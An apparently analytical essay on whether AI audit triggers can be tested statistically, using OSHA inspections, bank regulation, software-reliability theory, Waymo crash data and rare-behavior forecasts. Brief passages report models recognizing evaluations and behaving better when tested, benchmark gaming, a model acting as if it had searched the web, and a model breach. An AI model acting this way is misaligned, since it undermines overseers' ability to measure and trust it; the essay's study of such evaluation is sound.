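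Research on cybersecurity found that companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose these risks whether or not they were exposed to them. Audit triggers could become less predictive in the same way.

### Workplace inspections

The best evidence that a trigger can predict harm comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). From 1999 to 2014 it ran a program that chose workplaces for inspection by their injury rates. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. In 2008, a workplace could qualify for the primary list by having at least 11 injuries that led to time off, restricted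 work or a transfer per 100 full-time workers. The average for all private workplaces was 2.3.

Many local OSHA offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their list, so a computer chose some at random. Johnson and colleagues used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections and found a 9% fall in serious injuries, or 2.4 fewer injuries per inspected workplace over five years. They estimated that this was worth about $125,000 to society, 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024).

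They then estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented under other rules.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, relative to OSHA's rule |
|---|---|
| OSHA's rule: highest injury rate two years earlier | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 |

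Most of the gain comes from using a four-year injury record, a simple rule that any employer could understand. A four-year record is more likely to show a lasting problem than a single year's injury rate, which can be high by bad luck.

Part of the gain probably also comes from ranking workplaces by total injuries instead of injuries per worker. Suppose a shop with 50 workers has 6 injuries a year, or 12 per 100 workers, and a factory with 1,000 workers has 50, or 5 per 100. OSHA's rule puts the shop first, although the factory has more injuries. An AI regulator who ranked products by harm per user could make the same mistake.

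Johnson and colleagues predicted serious workplace injuries accurately. They built their model on half of the randomized sample and tested it on the other half. Among workplaces that OSHA had not assigned to inspection, the model explained 68% of the variation in serious injuries, and each additional injury it predicted corresponded to about one additional actual injury. This accuracy was possible because serious injuries were frequent. Workplaces not assigned to inspection had about 4.6 a year, so a few years of records provided a lot of information about each workplace.

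Employers had a reason to underreport injuries, because a workplace just above the cutoff was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below it. But reported rates did not cluster just under the cutoff. Johnson and colleagues note that *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017), which uses the same cutoffs, reached the same conclusion. Employers could hardly aim for a cutoff that changed most years and applied to injury rates from two years earlier. OSHA also checked a random sample of reports and fined employers for false ones. AI developers, by contrast, know the compute cutoff before they start training.

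The threat of inspection didn't improve safety either. Among workplaces that OSHA didn't inspect, those just above the cutoff had as many injuries afterwards as those just below. The workplaces above the cutoff may not have known about the threat, since OSHA told them they were on the list only when an inspector arrived. An AI company that knows an audit is coming might behave differently.

OSHA's current program may also select workplaces that report suspiciously few injuries or fail to report at all (Claims Journal, 2025), a feature worth copying.

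### Restaurants in Chicago

In 2015, Chicago began using a statistical model to decide which of its more than 15,000 food establishments to inspect first. The city had tested the model on two months of past inspections. Inspectors had found 55% of the critical violations in the first half of that period. If they had followed the model's order, they would have found 69% in the first half, and they would have found violations about a week earlier on average.

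Later research raised doubts about what the model was predicting. Singh and colleagues, in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2022), found that the model treated restaurants differently depending on which inspector visited them. Some inspectors record far more violations than others, and the model used the inspector as one of its predictors. If a strict inspector reports violations in 30% of kitchens and a lenient one reports them in 10% of equally clean kitchens, a model that puts the strict inspector's restaurants first will find more violations early without finding dirtier kitchens.

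The same could happen with AI audits, especially where companies choose their own auditors. If stricter auditors examined the largest models, compute would seem to predict failed audits even if those models were no more dangerous than smaller ones. Chicago's test also measured how well the model predicts the critical violations that inspectors record, not whether it predicts food poisoning.

### Banks

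Bank regulators have long used size as a trigger. In 2018, Congress raised the cutoff at which a US bank automatically faces stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023. Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed within the next two months, were also below the cutoff. The cutoff missed all three, and these were serious misses because the government feared that the panic would spread and guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature.

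Silicon Valley Bank was fragile for reasons that its total assets didn't measure. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble, and it owned long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. It had also roughly tripled in size in two years.

A lower cutoff might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, however. The Federal Reserve's main stress test for large banks in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, and examiners had already found weaknesses that the bank hadn't fixed. The three failures also don't prove that size is a useless measure. The largest banks may have survived partly because regulators watched them more closely.

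SRISK, a measure developed by the economists Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle, tries to capture more than size. It estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a market crash:

**SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − loss)**

D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, k is the share of assets it should hold as capital, usually 8%, and "loss" is the fraction of W it would probably lose in the crash. If a bank has $920 billion in debt and its shares, worth $80 billion, would probably lose half their value, its SRISK is 0.08 × 920 − 0.92 × 80 × 0.5, or about $37 billion.

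Brownlees and Engle tested the measure on the 2008 financial crisis. As early as the first quarter of 2005, it ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the most dangerous firms. All five later failed or needed help. Idier, Lamé and Mésonnier (2014) tested a closely related measure, a bank's expected loss when the market falls sharply, on 65 large US banks, but found that ordinary balance-sheet figures such as the capital ratio predicted losses in the crisis better. As in the OSHA study, a sophisticated measure may therefore add little to a simple one, though banking has far fewer events to test this on.

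### Which conditions AI meets

The four fields differ most in how many units a tester can compare and how often those units cause harm.

| Field | Units | Frequency of harm | Speed of change | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | 60,000 to 80,000 surveyed a year | Several serious injuries a year at each high-risk workplace | Slow | Reports from safe and dangerous workplaces alike |
| Chicago restaurants | More than 15,000 | Critical violations in about 15% of inspections | Slow | Inspections of every restaurant, but by uneven standards |
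| Large US banks | A few dozen above $100 billion | Years between crises | Usually slow, but a run can take days | Audited accounts and market prices |
| AI products | Probably thousands; no complete list | High for fraud, much lower for severe harm | Fast | Mostly news reports, with little on exposure |
| Frontier AI models | 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | No catastrophe so far | Fast | A few mandatory reports, mostly confidential |

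The forecast for frontier models comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

Some AI harms are frequent enough to test whether audit triggers predict them. Of the 1,498 incidents in the version of the MIT tracker that Giudici and colleagues used, 567 involve malicious actors, 314 system failures, 243 discrimination or toxic content, and 196 misinformation. Many products cause these harms, so a regulator could in principle compare popular products with obscure ones, as OSHA compares factories.

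But AI regulators lack records like OSHA's. OSHA surveys workplaces whether or not anyone got hurt, while most AI companies don't have to report when they've had no incidents. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because California requires collision reports and companies track their mileage, but only a few companies operate them. Insurers could help with other products, since they know which customers never make a claim. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool such data, but most AI risk is currently hidden in general policies, so insurers often don't know which customers use AI or how much.

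Employers report amputations to OSHA accurately but often miss injuries that develop slowly, such as hearing loss. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is similarly hard to record, so frequent reports wouldn't be enough to test a trigger for it. A tester would probably need to survey users of many chatbots, including chatbots nobody has complained about.

AI changes quickly, which makes it harder to predict any AI harm from past records. OSHA could use injury rates from two years earlier because a factory usually changes little in that time. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length grows 64-fold in two years, so a record of what agents did two years ago may be little help in predicting what they'll do next. A proxy's usefulness can also change quickly. In 2022, 68% of the incidents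 that Allmendinger and colleagues matched involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. By the first half of 2026, the share was 26%.

Frontier models are more like large banks than workplaces, because there are few of them and the harm that most worries regulators is rare. Unlike banks, they lack the decades of audited accounts that let economists test SRISK. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of about 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run at any time. Even with perfect records, that would be too few for the kind of test that worked for OSHA.

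## Why rare catastrophes make the tests unreliable

The tests that worked for factories rely on counting events, and no frontier AI model has caused a catastrophe so far. A clean record rules out very high risks, but not lower risks that would still justify an audit. It also provides almost no evidence about which developers are more dangerous.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose every developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance that n developer-years (one developer working for one year) pass without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that fits a clean record reasonably well, a tester sets this chance at 5%, the usual limit for calling a result surprising:

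(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

If no catastrophe happens in n developer-years, the 95% upper limit on each developer's yearly chance of causing one is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 15 developers have worked on frontier models for three years without a catastrophe, n is 45 and the exact limit is 6.4% a year. At that rate, the 15 developers would together cause about one catastrophe a year, and three years without any would still happen 5% of the time. So, at 95% confidence, the record rules out only rates above about one catastrophe a year across all 15 developers.

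In the earlier example of a $100 billion catastrophe, an audit paid for itself once the chance exceeded 0.02%. Showing that the rate is below 0.02% would take 3/0.0002, or 15,000 developer-years, which is 1,000 years for fifteen developers.

Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that their guidance prescribes the rule of three, and warns that the result can be higher than the true frequency. The 6.4% here is also an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower. A trial with 3,000 patients lowers the limit to 0.1%, but there aren't 3,000 frontier developers to study.

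The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly and for how long people looked before drawing conclusions from "zero events". Even when the harm is obvious, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, investigators might never trace it to an AI model. If they would recognize only half of all AI catastrophes as such, the upper limit doubles to about 13%.

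Comparing two clean records is even less reliable. Suppose 15 developers above a compute cutoff and 100 below it all go three years without a catastrophe. The upper limits are 6.4% and 1.0%. The first is about six times the second only because there are fewer developers above the cutoff, so the gap is not evidence that they are more dangerous.

### A handful of events

Now suppose that severe harms do happen occasionally and that the trigger is excellent. Flagged systems cause them at a rate of 1% a year, and other systems at 0.1%. If the tester observes both groups for the same number of system-years, each harm has a 10 in 11 chance of coming from the flagged group. If the trigger were worthless, that chance would be 1 in 2.

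With nine harms, only a split of 9 to 0 or 8 to 1 is uneven enough to rule out luck by the usual standard (for 8 to 1, p = 2 × (1 + 9) / 2^9 = 0.04). The chance of getting one of these two splits in the trigger's favor is

**(10/11)^9 + 9 × (10/11)^8 × (1/11) = 0.81**

This is the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. Researchers usually want at least 80%, so nine harms are just enough. With eight, the power falls to 47%, because a split of 7 to 1 is not statistically significant.

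One system-year in each group produces 0.011 harms on average, so observing nine harms would take about 820 system-years in each group. With 15 flagged systems at any time, that would take about 55 years. Fewer than nine harms may occur in that time by chance, so a careful tester would plan for a longer test.

| Yearly rate, flagged systems | Yearly rate, other systems | Harms needed | System-years needed in each group |
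|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9 | 820 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 72 | about 4,800 |
| 0.02% | 0.002% | 9 | about 41,000 |

The first row assumes an easy case for testing. A trigger that only doubles the regulator's odds of finding a dangerous system could still be worth having, but proving that it works requires eight times as many harms as in the first row.

Collecting more data on small models wouldn't help much, because when one group is much smaller than the other, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller one. The robotaxi company Waymo found this when it compared its 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles with human driving. The margin of error was almost the same whether the human record covered 100 million miles or trillions. Likewise, a regulator could add thousands of harmless models below the cutoff, but the estimate would still be imprecise because only 15 models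 are above it.

If all the harms fall in one group, the ratio of the two groups' harm rates is zero or infinite. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* objects to researchers who simply declare such a sample too small. The objection is fair, because six harms among flagged systems and none among an equal number of unflagged ones would be decent evidence that the trigger works (p = 2/2^6, or 0.03). The size of the effect would still be very uncertain, since the flagged systems could be anywhere from 1.2 to thousands of times as dangerous.

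A tester who wants to compare several measures at once would normally use logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. With one measure x and a chance of harm p, it is

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × x**

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warn that this method can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events. Part of the reason is that it estimates the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a group should have three harms on average, and one record contains one harm and another contains five. Their average is three, which is correct, but the average of ln(1) and ln(5) is 0.80, which corresponds to only 2.2 harms. On a log scale, an undercount lowers the average more than an equal overcount raises it, so the estimates tend to be too low. In the simplest model, which includes no measures, the estimated log-odds are too low by roughly 1 divided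 by twice the expected number of harms. This makes the odds about 15% too low with 3 expected harms and less than 3% too low with 20.

King and Zeng recommend corrections for this bias, and a tester should use them, but they can't make up for having too few events. Allison (2012) argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the difficulty comes from the small number of events, not their rarity. Twenty events in 1,000 cases are a problem, while 200 in 10,000 may be enough, although the rate is 2% in both. A medical researcher can often recruit ten times as many patients to get more events, but a regulator can't do the same with frontier developers. By a common rule of thumb, a regression needs about ten events for each measure in it, so comparing compute, users and test scores would take about 30 catastrophes.

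### When one event outweighs the rest

So far every harm has counted the same. Real harms differ enormously in size, and a test that adds up losses can depend almost entirely on the largest one. The Pareto distribution is a standard model of heavy-tailed harm, meaning harm so unevenly distributed that a few events account for much of the total. If m is the smallest loss that counts, the chance that an event's loss exceeds x is

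**(m / x)^α**

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the worst fraction q of events causes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of all harm. For example, if α were 1.2, the worst 1% of events would cause 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, of all harm.

A record of 50 events has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of containing none of the worst 1% of events. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the average loss across all events is $6 million, but the average outside the worst 1% is $3.2 million. A regulator who used a record without those worst events to decide whether audits are worth their cost would typically underestimate the average loss by almost half.

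Fifty events are also too few to establish how heavy the tail is. An estimate of α from that many events has a standard error of about α/√50, or 0.17, so the plausible range is roughly 0.9 to 1.5. At 1.5, the worst 1% of events account for 22% of the harm. Below 1, the model's average loss is infinite, and in practice the observed average keeps growing as the record gets longer.

If the record contains a giant event, that event determines which trigger looks best. Suppose 49 events cost $3 million each and one costs $500 million, for a total of $647 million. A compute trigger that flagged only the system behind the giant event would have caught 77% of the harm, while a user trigger that flagged the systems behind 30 of the small events would have caught 14%. If a tester counted events instead of dollars, the user trigger would win by 30 to 1. Neither measure is very satisfying, because the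 dollar comparison rests on a single event and the event count treats a $500 million disaster as no worse than a $3 million fraud.

### New models and shared failures

The rule of three also assumes that the next developer-year will be like the 45 before it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines a milder version of this problem. Programmers who repair a fault may introduce a worse one, so the repaired program has to run for a long time again before anyone can trust it as much as the old one. AI developers make a much bigger change when they replace the whole model. If only the past year's models resemble today's, only 15 of the 45 developer-years count, and the upper limit on the yearly risk rises from 6.4% to 18%.

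A developer might reply that its methods have proved themselves. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for that argument. If a method has produced n successful products and no failures, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is

**(n + 1) / (n + 2)**

After eight safe models, this gives a 90% chance that the next one is safe, which shows how little eight successes prove by themselves. The remaining 10% shouldn't be read as a forecast of disaster, because the calculation assumes we start out completely ignorant about AI, and nobody does. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this result probably too optimistic, since it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

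Systems that share a model can also fail together. Suppose 300 apps run for a year without a catastrophe. If they are independent, the upper limit is 1%. If they run on 10 models, with 30 apps each, and all the apps on a model always fail together, there are really only 10 trials and the limit is 26%. Real apps fall somewhere between these extremes. A standard formula for clustered data gives the effective number of independent apps as

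**300 / (1 + (30 − 1) × ρ)**

where ρ is the correlation between apps on the same model. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 apps are worth about 77.

The same clustering can make a proxy look much more predictive than it is. If one flaw in the largest model causes harm in all 30 of its apps, a tester who counts the apps separately has 30 events, all above the compute cutoff. With equal exposure on both sides of the cutoff, the coin-toss test gives a p-value of about two in a billion, even though the 30 harms share one cause and should count as one event.

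Different models don't necessarily fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of the same program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini discuss one explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Leading AI models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they probably share some weak points too.

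Whether safeguards fail independently matters when a company argues that several of them make a catastrophe extremely unlikely. Suppose a model has two safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a catastrophe happens only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01%, below the 0.02% at which an audit becomes worthwhile. If whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the other, the chance is 1%, fifty times that threshold.

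Testing can't easily show whether two versions of a program fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but they actually do so once in 10 million. A century of testing is less than a million hours, so it would most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

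### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Butler and Finelli were worried about computers that fly aircraft, which typically had to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. That is one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

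Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data on a program whose failure rate fell with each repair and extended the trend. On that trend, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that it would take 340,000 years to appear.

AI regulators face the same testing problem as aircraft engineers, even though nobody expects a chatbot to be as reliable as an autopilot. An audit stops being worth its cost when the catastrophe rate falls to 0.02% a year, or about 2 × 10^−8 an hour. Butler and Finelli call a system "ultrareliable" if its failure rate is below 10^−7 an hour, and they consider that level of reliability impossible to establish by testing.

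Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine the evidence with what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who knew nothing beforehand, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure will survive a further time t with probability

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore give even odds of three more, and only a 9% chance of another thirty. An observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

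An observer with good reasons to believe the system is safe can be more confident, but that confidence then comes almost entirely from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and the testers can run the system for only a thousand. The observer can conclude that the system meets the goal only if they more or less believed it before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini accept the use of prior beliefs but insist that they need a scientific foundation.

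*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Driverless cars

Cars are a more hopeful case because a fleet can accumulate exposure quickly and people agree on what counts as a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show they are safe. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3.0 / (1.09 × 10^−8), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover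 that distance.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% below human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The miles for deaths are about 70 times the miles for injuries in every row, simply because injuries are about 70 times as frequent.

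By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first row. They were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance on comparable streets. With 182 crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's rate is about 15%, so luck can't reasonably explain an 82% reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, found an 81% reduction over about 50 million miles, as reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

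Crashes with a serious injury or a death are rarer, but the difference is still clear, with about 3 for Waymo against 58 for human drivers. There is little data on deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths over this distance. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have no deaths 5% of the time, so even a fleet with no deaths would barely pass the test. One death would make the result inconclusive, because an average human fleet would have one death or none 21% of the time. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes freeways and motorcycles. Waymo's cars are probably much less deadly than human drivers, but that inference assumes the reduction in serious crashes carries over to deaths.

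Waymo's figures for individual cities show that a record of zero crashes can be much stronger evidence in one city than in another. Its cars had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% |
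| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The result for Los Angeles is overwhelming, and the one for Atlanta could easily be luck.

All these calculations assume that the cars and the way people use them stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini making this point about the RAND report while defending its conclusion. For instance, Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison doesn't show how safe the cars are there.

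Frontier AI lacks most of what makes the Waymo comparison possible. Regulators have 45 developer-years of data, no agreed unit of exposure and no baseline like human drivers.

### Two opposite errors

The absence of catastrophes in such a record does not prove safety. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk per developer is 0.02% or five times that. The chance of 45 developer-years without a catastrophe is 99.1% at the lower risk and 95.6% at the higher. After seeing the clean record, this person should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to only 51%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore barely help to distinguish the two risks, though an audit would be clearly worthwhile at the higher one and would only just cover its cost at the lower. If audits were already preventing some harm, the record would be even less informative.

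A single catastrophe can change how confident we should be in a proxy, but it can't settle whether the proxy works. Suppose there are 60 developers, 15 of them above a compute cutoff, and one of the 15 causes a catastrophe. If the cutoff were worthless, the catastrophe would occur above it 25% of the time. If developers above the cutoff were each ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe as those below, it would occur there 150/195, or 77%, of the time. A regulator who had considered these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 75% confident in the cutoff. That might justify keeping the rule, but there would still be a one in four chance that the cutoff is useless. A catastrophe at a developer below the cutoff would instead lower the regulator's confidence to about 24%, which wouldn't refute the cutoff either.

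The 75% figure also holds only if the regulator chose the cutoff before the catastrophe. If investigators check 20 worthless measures afterwards, and each flags a quarter of all developers, about five will have flagged the developer that failed.

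## Evidence to use when catastrophes are too few to count

A regulator who can't count catastrophes can still look at near misses, test scores, forecasts from small samples, calculations and expert opinion. How good this evidence has to be depends on the decision. If there are auditors for only five developers, the regulator needs to know which five are most dangerous. To decide whether an audit is worth $2 million, the regulator also needs an absolute figure, such as whether a developer's yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is above 0.02%. Absolute figures are much harder to get than rankings.

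### Near misses and small accidents

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who studied insurance records, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If a fixed ratio like this held for AI, a regulator could count 300 near misses for every disaster, and a developer with 600 near misses could be expected to have about two disasters.

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original data are no longer available. Later company records confirm that severe injuries are rarer than mild ones, but the ratio varies from company to company. The Safety Mag reports that minor injuries declined steadily for years while serious ones stayed the same. Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality* cites a Campbell Institute white paper that suggests a likely reason, which is that only some near misses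 could have killed anyone, and these have different root causes from the rest. For example, giving warehouse workers gloves prevents cut fingers but not deaths from a forklift with bad brakes.

Small accidents can help predict serious ones at the same site. According to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, a US government study found that less severe events in a mine help predict a later death there. Both may depend on how well the mine is run. Small incidents might also help rank AI developers with similar products and reporting habits. But a chatbot's invented citations are probably poor evidence of whether an agent will escape from a test environment.

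The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) weights each near miss by its estimated risk of reactor core damage. It set up a program to find accident precursors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts enter an event into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the core. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

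The most dramatic events aren't always the most dangerous. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire and burned for 41 minutes. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below the threshold for counting that kind of event at that plant as a precursor. A faulty fan controller at the Catawba plant did count as one, because it impaired a backup diesel generator for 274 days. In *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

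Weighting each near miss by its chance of having led to a catastrophe could reverse a ranking of AI developers. Suppose one developer reports 50 near misses, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and another reports two, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The second developer looks safer by count, but its near misses add up to 40 times the risk (0.002 against 0.00005).

This method works only if the model includes the ways an accident can happen. That seems a reasonable assumption for American reactors, since Hunter reports that the decade's events revealed no new ways for components to fail. No comparable model exists for AI. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, nobody could calculate how close the breach came to a catastrophe, because nobody knows all the steps that would lead from one to the other. A regulator could still sort near misses by how many safeguards were left, which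 would be cruder than the NRC's method but better than a plain count.

### Test scores in place of harm

Medical researchers often can't wait for enough deaths either, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumor size. They call this a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually break this down into four conditions:

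1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the last condition is

**P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)**

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why the fourth condition matters. Heart attack survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide, drugs that suppressed those beats. CAST enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, then gave some the drug and others a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The surrogate had improved as planned, but the drugs also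 affected the heart in ways the count of irregular beats didn't capture.

In this case, the treatment is safety training, the surrogate is a benchmark score and the true outcome is harm. Suppose two developers each reduce the share of the benchmark's dangerous requests that their models help with from 10% to 2%. One teaches its model to recognize danger, while the other trains its model on questions that resemble the benchmark. The scores are the same, but the second model will probably do more harm, so the benchmark fails the fourth condition.

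*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions of how often several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models would misbehave with what the models did after release. One set of predictions came from a benchmark of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among types of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the benchmark predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Using the new model to replay recent real conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

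One reason may be that models can recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labeled about 99% or more of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it notices a test can score well without being safer in use.

Replaying conversations is more realistic, but it also has limits. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst prediction, which was 21 times too low, was for how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million.

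These failures are common and mostly minor, so OpenAI could check the predictions. Nobody can check the fourth condition for a catastrophe, because that requires enough catastrophes to compare. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions are hard to verify even in medicine and match his definition exactly only when the outcomes are yes-or-no.

But an audit trigger doesn't have to meet all four conditions. Irregular beats helped doctors find the patients most at risk, even though suppressing the beats was harmful. A benchmark could likewise help to choose which models to audit and still be a bad way to judge whether the audit made them safer. However, developers can train for any score a regulator uses, and once they do, the score may also stop being useful for identifying the dangerous models.

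### Extrapolating from the worst answers in a test

Hydrologists estimate the height of a 1,000-year flood from the distribution of the highest river levels in a century of records. Auditors can apply the same statistics, called extreme value theory, to a language model that has never failed a test, because some of its answers come closer to failure than others.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability p. This is the chance that the model will respond to the prompt in a particular bad way, for example with instructions for making chlorine gas. They convert p into a score

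**ψ = −ln(−ln p)**

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

**ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = a × ψ + b**

Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in a much larger set.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the tenth-worst has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst has 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, between the worst 1 in 100 and the worst 1 in 1,000. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, to −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of about 1.7%, although no prompt in the test was above 0.01%.

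In tests on requests for dangerous chemicals and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. In 34% of cases the forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. The study's largest extrapolations covered about a thousandfold increase in prompts, while a popular model answers billions.

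Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) describe two assumptions behind the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The line has to stay straight far beyond the test, and the test has to include the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million uses a new kind of attack, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, but ten billion uses will include about 100 of them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 models on toxic prompts written by real users, counting an offensive first word as a failure, and the forecast was too low for every model.

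Small samples can also make models appear to differ when they don't. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how heavy the tail of toxic answers was for one model, with and without random noise in its inputs. The two estimates differed by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, which looked like a substantial effect, but by only 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

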